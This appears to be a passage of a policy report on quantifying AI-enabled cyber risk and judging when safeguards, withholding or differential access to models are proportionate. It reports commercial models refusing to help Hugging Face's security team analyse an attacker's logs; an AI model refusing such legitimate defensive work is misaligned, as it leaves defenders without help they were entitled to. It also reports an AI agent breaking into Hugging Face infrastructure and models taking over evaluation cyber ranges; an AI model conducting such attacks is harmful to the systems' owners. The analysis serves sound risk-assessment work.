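A commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that the method finds the disagreements that matter most. They suggested showing experts the model and asking directly how much damage it would cause in a year. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the answers, and the final estimate does not show this. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate only a total may each have a different attack in mind.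 They conceded that the benefit of narrow questions might be lost when the answers are combined. They hope to check each method against the other, but a study of a single scenario with human experts costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. A large developer could easily afford that, but the time is a bigger problem because companies release new models every few months.

The evidence that risk models help researchers choose tests is mixed. SaferAI found that the estimated loss depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, probably because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic. This supports the pilot study's call for more realistic tests. Murray and colleagues found that none of their four factors stood out as the main source of uncertainty, so it is less clear which part of an attack those tests should cover.

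SaferAI also reports that, in the small-firm ransomware scenario, gaining administrator rights is a greater obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers using the AI of late 2025. However, the study's most likely values for the chance of success without AI are 70 per cent for gaining rights and 65 per cent for moving between machines, so moving between machines is already harder. SaferAI's post may instead use averages across the whole range of estimates. Either way, the difference is too small to determine which test a developer should run next.

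### Limits stated as harm

To check a model against a limit on total harm, a developer has to estimate the total. SaferAI's scenarios are too narrow for this, because the researchers had to specify each attack in detail before experts could estimate its risk. Murray and colleagues propose working out how much of the wider risk each scenario represents and scaling the limit to match. A limit of $1 billion would become $50 million for a scenario thought to represent 5 per cent of all losses. But no one has good data on these shares, and if the true share were 10 per cent, the scenario's limit should be $100 million.

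One advantage of numerical predictions is that they can turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses barely change, its makers have to review it, whereas a prediction of "significant" uplift could be consistent with almost any outcome. But losses are an imperfect test, because AI models, attackers and defences all change at once, and a rise may have several causes. SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against incident data. Its researchers want to publish predictions before controlled trials, which would test them more fairly by isolating the effect of AI.

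### Missing data and opponents who adapt

To calculate how often attacks succeed, researchers need to count failed attacks too. Attackers do not publish their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Data on how many attacker groups exist and how often they attack are also scarce.

Even total losses from cybercrime are very uncertain. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre came to $16.6 billion for 2024. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI figure covers complaints to one agency, while the global estimate includes spending on defence, so they need not match. But starting from the FBI figure would make the result about thirty times smaller.

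Murray and colleagues use ranges and expert review to deal with poor data, though they acknowledge that a reviewer who sees a finished estimate may stay too close to it. A better reply to the objection about poor data is that someone who calls a risk "moderate" has the same gaps in their data but does not show how large they are.

Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Clop was known for double extortion, but now mostly steals data without encrypting it, so a model of its earlier attacks would include an encryption step it no longer needs. Defenders change too, but SaferAI keeps defences fixed in its estimates because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from simple attacks, their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. If it prevented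 all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain. They did not test how far AI might help defenders against more skilled attackers.

Other reactions would raise the estimate in some cases and lower it in others. The commenter on SaferAI's post pointed out that if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attack, but they will also run out of easy targets and victims will spend more on defence. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are static. The researchers could link the number of attacks to profits, but experts would then have to estimate how strong the link is, with even less evidence.

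### Losses that an average hides

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in any year. If the attacks are independent, about ten firms have a loss in a typical year, and more than twenty almost never do. If all the firms depend on the same software and a single flaw exposes them together, no firm loses anything in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 firms lose $1 million each. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases. A government or an insurer that prepared for $10 million would cope with the first case and be overwhelmed in the second.

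Banks use two measures that can help with this problem. Value at Risk (VaR) is the level that losses have a given probability of staying within. Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) is the average loss across the remaining, worst cases. In the shared-software example, the 95 per cent VaR is zero, because there is a 99 per cent chance of no loss. The CVaR is $200 million, the average over the worst 5 per cent of years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes both among the measures analysts could use for frontier AI.

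SaferAI does not yet provide such figures, because its ranges cover only uncertainty about the average year. Murray and colleagues accept that they therefore probably underestimate the risk when rare disasters cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately. Even a good estimate of bad years would not predict when the next one will come. Kovrr, a company that sells cyber risk models, notes in *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026) that an organisation could stay below its expected loss for a decade and then exceed its one-in-a-hundred figure twice in eighteen months.

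### Outgrown tests and false precision

By July 2026 the best models could solve about 93 per cent of Cybench, so it is nearly saturated. SaferAI's estimate for any factor that depends on Cybench would therefore barely change for a more capable model. Anterola and colleagues reject Cybench for this reason and rely mainly on AISI's simulated corporate network. This test is closer to a real attack, but evaluators typically run it only about ten times per model. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 3 to 56 per cent.

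SaferAI's researchers plan to add cyber ranges, incident records and transcripts of what models do. That would make the estimates less dependent on any one test. It would also give the experts more work, because they would have to judge what different combinations of results imply.

A precise figure can make these problems easy to forget. Touzet and colleagues support quantification but warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight. In *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*, Jack Jones, who created a widely used method for measuring companies' cyber risk, urges banks to aim for accuracy instead of precision. If the actual loss is $400 million, a forecast of $50 million to $500 million is accurate, while a forecast of $172.8 million is precise but inaccurate.

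SaferAI argues that words, like numbers, are easy to misuse, since a company can quietly reinterpret "significant" when the original meaning becomes inconvenient. But a company could adjust the percentages in a risk model just as quietly. Numbers therefore have an advantage here only if the company publishes its assumptions, so that outsiders can see which one has changed.

### What other industries show

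Supporters of quantification often point to nuclear power. Regulators at first argued that physical barriers would contain the radioactive material even in the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue that such accidents were improbable enough. The first systematic estimate, a 1975 study called WASH-1400, traced how separate failures could combine and assigned probabilities to them. Critics attacked the study, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But it had found that much of the risk came from apparently minor events, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from a combination of apparently minor equipment failures and human errors.

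This is good evidence for the value of tracing complete paths to harm, but weaker evidence for the exact probabilities, which remained in dispute. The estimates became useful to regulators only after years of further work. The Commission now uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, which for 100 reactors means less than one case a century on average.

Aviation has an even stricter limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But neither aviation nor the nuclear industry relies on probabilities alone. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens, and a nuclear plant must withstand a set list of severe accidents. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and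 excludes probability estimates from certification because nobody can verify them. It uses such estimates only for new hazards without a record of evidence, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

A closer precedent is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jones created. Companies use it to estimate their cyber losses in money and manage them like other business risks. A company can inspect its own network and knows what it has to lose, but an AI developer has to estimate losses for victims around the world whose defences it has never seen. According to Touzet and colleagues, practical versions of FAIR also often assume that losses are independent and not extreme, which can hide disasters like the one in the shared-software example.

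Cyber insurers have pushed for such financial estimates, but they face the same difficulties. A review by Eling (2020) found a serious lack of data on rare, expensive incidents, and one attack can affect many policyholders at once. Insurers that underestimate a risk can change their prices when policies come up for renewal, but a developer that does so cannot withdraw model weights it has already published.

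Three conditions helped these methods succeed, and AI misuse meets them only in part:

- **Failure data.** Police complaints, ransom payments and insurance claims provide some evidence on ordinary crime. There is little evidence on rare catastrophes, or on how much of any loss AI caused.
- **Stable systems.** This condition does not hold. A reactor stays much the same for years, while AI models, attackers and defences can change within months.
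- **A regulator's target.** Laws in California and New York define catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They do not say what probability of such harm is acceptable, and who should decide that is still a matter of dispute.

The first condition is the easiest to improve. Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reports required by new laws to become a valuable source of data.

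### Combining numbers with judgement

The simplest compromise is to sort risks into ordinal tiers, which rank them without giving their exact size. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Tiers are quick to use and suit weak evidence. But a risk in tier four is not necessarily twice as large as one in tier two, so an assessor cannot add tier numbers together to find the total risk.

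Another approach is to keep the numbers but base decisions on the whole range. If the range lies entirely above a limit, the developer can act without knowing the exact figure. If the limit falls inside the range, the developer needs better evidence or has to decide how cautious to be. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to support threshold decisions under this kind of uncertainty.

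Anterola and colleagues reason similarly about public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Their estimate of $67.9 billion assumes that cybercrime costs $500 billion. If the true cost were $100 billion, the estimate would fall to about $13.6 billion, still well above the legal figure of $1 billion they use for reference. Their result for access limited to verified users is less robust because it changes with the assumptions. The conclusion about public access is also weaker than it looks, since this test varies the cost of cybercrime but not the estimates of how much AI helps attackers. In addition, the legal figure concerns a single incident, while their estimate adds up a year of mostly small attacks.

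Koessler and colleagues offer a third compromise, which is to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds and then base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In an invented example, a regulator allows a model to add no more than $1 billion a year in expected losses. Researchers estimate that a model with ability A would add $100 million, one with ability B $400 million, and one with ability C $6 billion. They set the capability threshold at C, so the developer then only has to test whether a new model has that ability. The threshold would stay at C if the true figures were all double the estimates or a fifth of them, but it would move to B if they were triple. The method can therefore work despite large errors, as long as the estimates differ widely from one ability to the next.

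The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds because it considers risk estimates too unreliable at present. It cites the lack of historical data, the possibility of new kinds of failure, and the difficulty of predicting how people will use a model. It accepts that risk thresholds could provide a more direct basis for decisions once reliable methods exist. The Forum and Koessler and colleagues both want developers to base today's decisions on capabilities, but they disagree about whether rough risk estimates are already good enough to help set capability thresholds. The proposal by Koessler and colleagues seems better, because developers already make assumptions about harm when they set these thresholds, and a rough estimate at least makes those assumptions visible.

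The first attempts to apply the idea to cyber still fall well short of it. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all companies, including Anthropic, which dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026. A model would reach the threshold once evaluators could show that its rate of completing AISI's corporate network attack was above zero. But they say they chose this threshold because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and that it does not depend on their estimate of the harm. Their numbers help explain why the threshold matters, but a company could have chosen the same one without them.

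The table sets out which decisions each form of assessment can support on present evidence.

| Form of assessment | Decisions it can support now | Decisions it cannot yet support |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative threat model | Which attackers and steps to study; which requests to block | Whether a safeguard reduces harm enough |
| Capability test | Whether a model has reached a defined ability; when to strengthen safeguards | How much harm a release would cause |
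| Ordinal risk tiers | Which risks need attention first | Whether many smaller risks add up to an unacceptable total |
| Numerical scenario with ranges | Which assumptions to investigate; how effective a safeguard would have to be; roughly where to set a capability threshold | A choice between options whose ranges overlap |
| Single expected-loss figure | Rough comparisons when most assumptions stay the same | Release decisions; preparation for rare disasters |
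| Risk threshold applied directly to a model | None reliably; it can guide the choice of capability thresholds | Approval or refusal of a release |

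## When is a restriction proportionate to the cyber risk?

A developer needs more than a reliable estimate of harm to decide how far to restrict a model. Criminals and the engineers who fix flaws often need the same help, so a measure that hinders one group usually hinders the other to some degree. Lawyers in the European Union judge such trade-offs by proportionality, which requires that a measure be suitable to its aim, be no more burdensome than necessary, and do enough good to justify the burden.

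### The legal test and AI evaluations

EU law tests whether a public measure is proportionate in three steps. A measure is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim consistently and has at least a minimum effect. It is necessary if no milder measure would work as well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Balance is a separate step because even the mildest way of achieving an aim can be too burdensome. If closing every email account were the only way to stop the last 1 per cent of fraudulent emails, it would be necessary for that aim, but the burden would far outweigh the benefit. Courts leave regulators some discretion when a case depends on complex technical evidence.

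*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to one kind of measure, a regulator's demand that a company evaluate its model. Many of the researchers work for the European Commission's AI Office, which organised the workshops behind the paper. But they wrote in a personal capacity (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026), so the paper is not official guidance.

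An evaluation's effectiveness is its informational value, or how much its result reveals about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose judging this by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in a model's performance, specific to the risk in question, and rigorous as a measurement. A cyber range without defenders is less realistic, and a saturated benchmark is less sensitive.

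To judge necessity, the regulator compares the burdens of evaluations that are about equally informative. Burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the evaluation, and how far it intrudes on the company's business or on sensitive parts of the model. To judge balance, the regulator weighs how informative a single evaluation is against its burden. A heavier burden is easier to justify if the model looks dangerous, the company is large, or the company itself caused the difficulty.

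The paper's example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compare three ways to test for this.

| Evaluation | What the model faces | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Artificial flaws in sections of code that the tester points out | Failure is reassuring; success is weak evidence of risk | Low; self-contained and cheap to run |
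| BountyBench | A wider range of attack tasks, closer to professional conditions | How far the model gets and how it fails | Higher; several systems to set up and coordinate |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws | Similar abilities, with more statistical certainty | Apparently the highest |

A regulator could require HonestCyberEval for every model and demand the other tests only if there are signs of higher risk. A model that cannot exploit a flaw after the tester has pointed to it is unlikely to find and exploit one in the real world.

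The example also shows that the necessity step rules out little. All three methods pass it, because each can provide some level of information that the others cannot match at a lower burden. The choice between them therefore depends on balance. Mougan and colleagues offer considerations for striking that balance, but no formula and no figures for the methods' cost or informational value. The cheap first stage is probably of little use for the leading models of 2026, which would pass it and go on to the expensive tests.

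### Extending the test to safeguards and release limits

Mougan and colleagues apply the test only to evaluations. Applying it to safeguards and release limits extends their argument, and the comparison is imperfect because a safeguard is meant to prevent harm rather than produce information. Users also bear much of the burden of a safeguard, whereas the developer bears most of the burden of an evaluation. The EU principle binds public authorities, so a company that restricts its own model can use the test as a guide but has no duty under that principle to pass it.

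Under this extension, a restriction is suitable if it hinders the attackers it is meant to stop. A refusal built into a downloadable model may deter a casual user, but a skilled group can remove it. So a safeguard can be suitable against one attacker in a threat model and useless against another.

A restriction is necessary if no milder one would prevent as much harm. If a classifier that blocks only requests for working exploits stops as many attacks as one that blocks all questions about software flaws, the broader classifier is unnecessary, because it hinders defenders for no benefit. Usually, however, the broader restriction prevents slightly more harm, and the developer has to decide whether that justifies the extra burden on defenders.

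Safeguards on AI models can obstruct defenders in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company's security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) identifies the model that refused as Anthropic's Opus, although Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes that Hugging Face did not name the providers. Nobody has measured how often safeguards obstruct defenders in this way or how much time defenders lose.

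### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how a developer could weigh these costs. M is the expected annual loss that an unrestricted release would add. Safeguards would prevent 70 per cent of M but cost defenders $20 million a year in lost benefits. Withholding the model would prevent only 90 per cent, because someone might still steal it, and would cost defenders $90 million a year. The table uses the $112.8 million from the earlier ransomware example as M.

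| Option | Remaining losses | Lost defensive benefit | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | $112.8m | $0 | $112.8m |
| Safeguards | $33.8m | $20m | $53.8m |
| Withholding | $11.3m | $90m | $101.3m |

Safeguards are clearly the best option. Compared with safeguards, withholding the model prevents another $22.6 million in losses but costs an extra $70 million. Withholding is still better than unrestricted release, so a developer that compared only those two would withhold the model and think the decision well justified.

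The best option changes with M:

- Safeguards are worth their cost if 0.7 × M is more than $20 million, so M must be above about $29 million.
- Withholding is better than safeguards if the additional 0.2 × M is more than the additional $70 million, so M must be above $350 million.

Below about $29 million, neither restriction pays. Between the two values, safeguards are best, and the developer doesn't need to know M precisely.

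The estimate of how well safeguards work also has some room for error. With M at $112.8 million, safeguards would remain the best option even if they prevented only 28 per cent of the losses. This margin is useful because it is hard to measure how much harm a classifier prevents.

### Compared with what?

The value of M depends on what attackers could do without the model. The figure of $112.8 million comes from comparing a world with AI to one without it. Suppose existing tools and older models already provide half of that uplift, and a rival open-weight model provides 80 per cent of it. Assume for now that the costs to defenders stay the same.

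| Comparison | M | Unrestricted release | Safeguards | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $112.8m | $112.8m | **$53.8m** | $101.3m |
| Existing tools and older models | $56.4m | $56.4m | **$36.9m** | $95.6m |
| Rival open-weight model | $22.6m | **$22.6m** | $26.8m | $92.3m |

The first two comparisons favour safeguards. The third favours no restriction because it counts the rival model as a substitute for attackers but not for defenders, a mistake that is easy to make in practice. If defenders can also get 80 per cent of the benefit from the rival model, safeguards cost them only $4 million and withholding $18 million. The total costs are then $22.6 million for unrestricted release, $10.8 million for safeguards and $20.3 million for withholding, so safeguards are again the best option.

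A rival model therefore weakens the case for a restriction only if it replaces more of what attackers lose than of what defenders lose. Commey examines this using three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and the many separate defenders who maintain software and networks. Under a restriction, sophisticated adversaries might steal the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign alternative. Each group finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ per year. Compared with a restriction, a release adds the following to a group's expected capability after t years:

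Added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute after t years. Commey's illustrative values of λ are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.39q to the adversaries' capability after one year and 0.50q to the defenders'. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes, gain almost the full q. If λ were instead 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the adversaries would gain 3.7 times as much as the defenders.

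Nobody has measured these rates, so no one can yet use the formula to settle a real decision. But it shows why a developer should say which attackers a restriction is meant to stop. Withholding a model could work well against petty criminals but may mainly delay defenders if the aim is to stop a foreign intelligence service.

The choice of comparison also affects who is responsible for the total risk. A comparison with no AI measures what AI as a whole does to losses, while a comparison with rival models measures what one company can change on its own. The comparison with rivals is more useful for that company's decision, but if every company relies on it, the total risk can creep up. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, warns that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. A regulator that can bind all the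 companies has less reason to treat a rival's release as fixed.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models matter most for this comparison because attackers can remove their safeguards and no developer can withdraw them. AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines its results on short tasks and cyber ranges. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Other evidence comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI produced with CAISI, the US government's testing body, and from *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), which compares 19 open-weight and seven closed models on a cyber threat intelligence benchmark.

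| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with a closed model released four months earlier |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Level with a closed model released almost seven months earlier |
| Barry | Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months behind |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Corporate network range | Kimi K3 | One success in ten attempts, against six or seven for the best closed models |
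| UK AISI and CAISI | Exploits for 41 browser flaws | Kimi K3 | Ran its own code on the target in none; the best closed models averaged 20 |
| *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* | Threat intelligence | The two best of 19 | Level with or above the two strongest closed models tested |

Open-weight models appear to trail by roughly four to seven months on cyberattack tasks, though the lag varies widely between tasks. Epoch AI estimates that their lag in general abilities has averaged four months since January 2026.

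A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about 40 per cent as long. The leading closed models have also improved since the summer. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security team, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI has not yet reported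 results from other companies' models on this range, so it is unknown how far open-weight models lag in attacking such networks.

The value of restricting a particular ability therefore depends on how easily attackers can get it elsewhere. Kimi K3 can already take over a small, weakly defended network, though unreliably, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. As free models get better at such attacks, a closed model's refusal to help with them prevents less harm. A refusal to write complete browser exploits prevents more, because the best open-weight model could not write any in the July tests.

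Open-weight models may also be cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, the tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. For an older pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. The figures could also overstate the advantage of open-weight models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the proper comparison is the total cost of reaching a given quality, since a cheap model may produce more false leads for people to check. Large models are also difficult to run. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised processors, which few small criminal groups or hospitals own.

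### What is a four-month lead worth?

Suppose that, in the invented example, a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards four months after the developer's decision. Attackers and defenders can then both use the rival model, so the developer's restriction prevents no further losses and imposes no further costs. Over the four months, safeguards prevent $26.3 million in losses at a cost of $6.7 million, a net gain of $19.7 million. Withholding the model prevents $33.8 million in losses at a cost of $30 million, a net gain of $3.8 million.

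Both net gains are a third of their full-year size. Safeguards remain the best option, and the break-even values of $29 million and $350 million do not change. A competitor's imminent release is therefore a weaker reason to drop safeguards than it may seem.

The ranking can change if some costs are fixed. Suppose the developer would have to spend $25 million on building the safeguards, on top of the cost to defenders. The safeguards would still produce a net gain of $34 million over a year, but a net loss of $5.3 million over four months. In the four-month case, withholding would be the best option because it doesn't require the safeguards. A developer that has already built its safeguards for an earlier model wouldn't have this fixed cost.

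The ranking can also change if defenders use the delay to patch. After the rival's release, attackers cause another $75.2 million in losses over the rest of the year. Withholding would rank above safeguards if the delay led defenders to prevent just over 21 per cent more of those later losses than they would under safeguards. They would have to do this without the withheld model, unless the developer gave some of them early access.

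Commey calculates the chance that such early access works, meaning that selected defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about 13 months. A four-month window then has about a 50 per cent chance of success, and a one-year window about 70 per cent. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window has only an 11 per cent chance, and extending it hardly helps. These figures are for one representative group of defenders, so many others could remain unprotected even if that group succeeds.

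The main obstacle may be the speed of patching. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, observe that AI currently speeds up the discovery of flaws more than the development of patches, which engineers have to test so that they don't break working systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A hospital with old equipment probably cannot do that, and four extra months will help it only if someone pays for the work.

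### Uncertain and irreversible harm

Suppose that, instead of knowing M, the developer considers it equally likely to be $11.28 million, $112.8 million or $1.128 billion.

| Option | M = $11.3m | M = $112.8m | M = $1,128m | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | **$11.3m** | $112.8m | $1,128m | $417.4m |
| Safeguards | $23.4m | **$53.8m** | $358.4m | $145.2m |
| Withholding | $91.1m | $101.3m | **$202.8m** | **$131.7m** |

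Each option is best for one value of M. Cost–benefit reasoning favors the option with the lowest average cost, which is now withholding. The developer's middle estimate has not changed, but the high value raises the average of M to $417 million, above the break-even point of $350 million. Ordinary cost–benefit reasoning can therefore justify considerable caution if the analyst uses the whole range and not just the most likely value.

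This approach is weak because it needs probabilities that a developer cannot determine from the available evidence on cyber misuse. If the developer gives the middle value a 50 per cent chance and the others 25 per cent each, the average of M falls to $341 million and safeguards become slightly cheaper than withholding.

Supporters of precaution therefore want developers and regulators to act against severe harm before its probability is clear. One strict version compares only the worst cases. In this example, this rule favors withholding, which has the lowest worst-case cost of the three options, at $202.8 million. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting for evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. According to *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, the evidence on AI-enabled hacking is partial and experts' predictions differ widely.

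These arguments support some measures better than others. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* mainly defends rules that increase transparency and accountability, which produce evidence and place little burden on defenders. Withholding a model burdens defenders much more and may produce less evidence, because fewer people use the model. Precaution is also harder to apply when both releasing and withholding a model could end badly. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that access restrictions could leave defenders dangerously unprepared if nobody uses the time to strengthen defences. Trying to avoid the worst outcome therefore doesn't settle whether to risk an attack with a released model or a later attack on unprepared organisations.

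Precaution can also take the form of a limit on how often a catastrophe may occur, whatever the model's benefits. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, surveys such limits for events that kill at least 1,000 people. They range from one event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Limits that differ by a factor of a million give a developer little guidance, and nobody can estimate the frequency of rare cyber catastrophes precisely enough to apply them.

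The case for precaution is strongest when a decision cannot be reversed. In the example with three equally likely values of M, a developer that learned the true value before choosing would release the model freely in the low case, add safeguards in the middle case and withhold the model in the high case. Its average cost would be $89.3 million, which is $42.4 million less than the best choice without that knowledge. A test that revealed M would therefore be worth up to $42.4 million a year. This is one way to measure the informational value that Mougan and colleagues want regulators to weigh. But the test is worth this much only if the developer can still act on the result, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. It cannot do that after publishing the weights.

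This suggests that different decisions need different standards of proof. Cost–benefit reasoning suits safeguards on a hosted model, because the developer can later tighten or loosen them, although it cannot undo attacks that have already happened. Publishing the weights of a model with new cyber abilities should require stronger evidence that M is low. That evidence may be hard to obtain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that evaluations may be better at revealing danger than at providing assurance of safety. Mougan and colleagues take a similar approach to testing, giving considerable weight to continuing evaluations until the evaluators have enough confidence in the estimated risk. They also note that precaution is a binding principle in EU law.

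Even a stricter standard of proof would not always favour closed models. Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested, even though the model counts irreversible losses against open release. Controlled access was best in 18 per cent of them, a share that ranged from 8 to 32 per cent depending on how widely the assumptions could vary. The shares are not probabilities, and Commey did not estimate the inputs from data, but the results still give reason to doubt any claim that one policy is always proportionate.

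### Who bears the costs and who suffers the harm?

Adding up costs and benefits also hides who bears them. In the original example, safeguards prevent $79 million in losses a year. Suppose the developer would lose $15 million in revenue by adding them, but would suffer only 5 per cent of the losses from misuse, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It would give up $15 million to save $3.9 million, so it would have a financial reason to release the model without safeguards. Most of the harm would fall on firms that may never have used the model.

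A developer can also have a financial reason to restrict a model too much. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the developer, whether or not it improves security. The developer benefits while the defenders it excludes are left worse off. An outside reviewer therefore cannot assume that a developer's restrictions are proportionate just because it gave up some sales to impose them.

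Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as "trailing-edge organizations", which often run critical systems but have long underinvested in security. They are less likely than large technology companies to receive early access to a powerful model, and less able to recover from an attack if criminals obtain one. Anthropic's first programme for Claude Mythos Preview gave early access mainly to large American firms, although much of the world's important digital infrastructure is outside the United States.

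*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that open-weight models can make defenders less dependent on a few closed providers, because defenders can adapt the models and run them on their own systems. But the organisations with the least money and expertise are the least able to do this, and the attackers who threaten them can use the same models.

Commey would have a release review estimate separately, for each group, how soon it could find a substitute and how much capability a release would add, and, for defenders, how quickly they could turn access into working protection. In the invented example, such a review could show that most of the $20 million cost of safeguards falls on a few thousand security researchers whom the developer could identify and exempt. The original safeguards would then fail the necessity test, because a version with exemptions would prevent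 nearly the same harm at a much lower cost.

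## Which measures lie between open release and withholding a model?

Instead of either releasing a model openly or withholding it, a developer can check who its users are, train the model to refuse certain requests, block or record what gets past the refusals, and release the model to a few groups at a time. Each of these measures hinders some of the attackers in a threat model and barely affects others, so developers usually combine them. A developer can also exempt known security researchers from a safeguard.

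### Promote, manage or deny access

Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed a scheme called differential access. A developer decides who can use a model's cyber abilities, and how easily, with the aim of helping defenders more than attackers. The scheme has three approaches, which become more restrictive as the abilities become more dangerous:

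- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk abilities. The developer makes them widely available and encourages important defenders to use them.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk abilities. The developer controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority.
- **Deny by Default** suits the most dangerous abilities, comparable to those of a state. Only a few selected defenders get them.

Some defenders keep access even under the strictest approach, because attackers may later obtain similar abilities and defenders need time to prepare.

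IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes a process in which a developer first assesses what the model can do, including what other companies could make it do with extra training or tools. The developer then sets a specific goal, such as giving vulnerability researchers early access, and rates possible defenders on whether they can use the model securely and how much other organisations, or society, depend on them. Finally, the developer picks one of the three approaches and the controls to go with it.

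In the earlier ransomware example, a developer might promote a tool that checks whether a firm's software is up to date, and manage access to a model that finds new flaws in the file-sharing application, starting with the application's maker. The accounting firm would rank low on both parts of the rating, since it has no security staff and few others depend on it. A small water utility is a harder case because thousands of people depend on it, but it may not have anyone who can run a powerful model safely.

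Developers also make these choices with limited information about attackers. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that developers cannot see the US government's classified intelligence, which might show that a neglected sector is under attack.

### Checking who the user is

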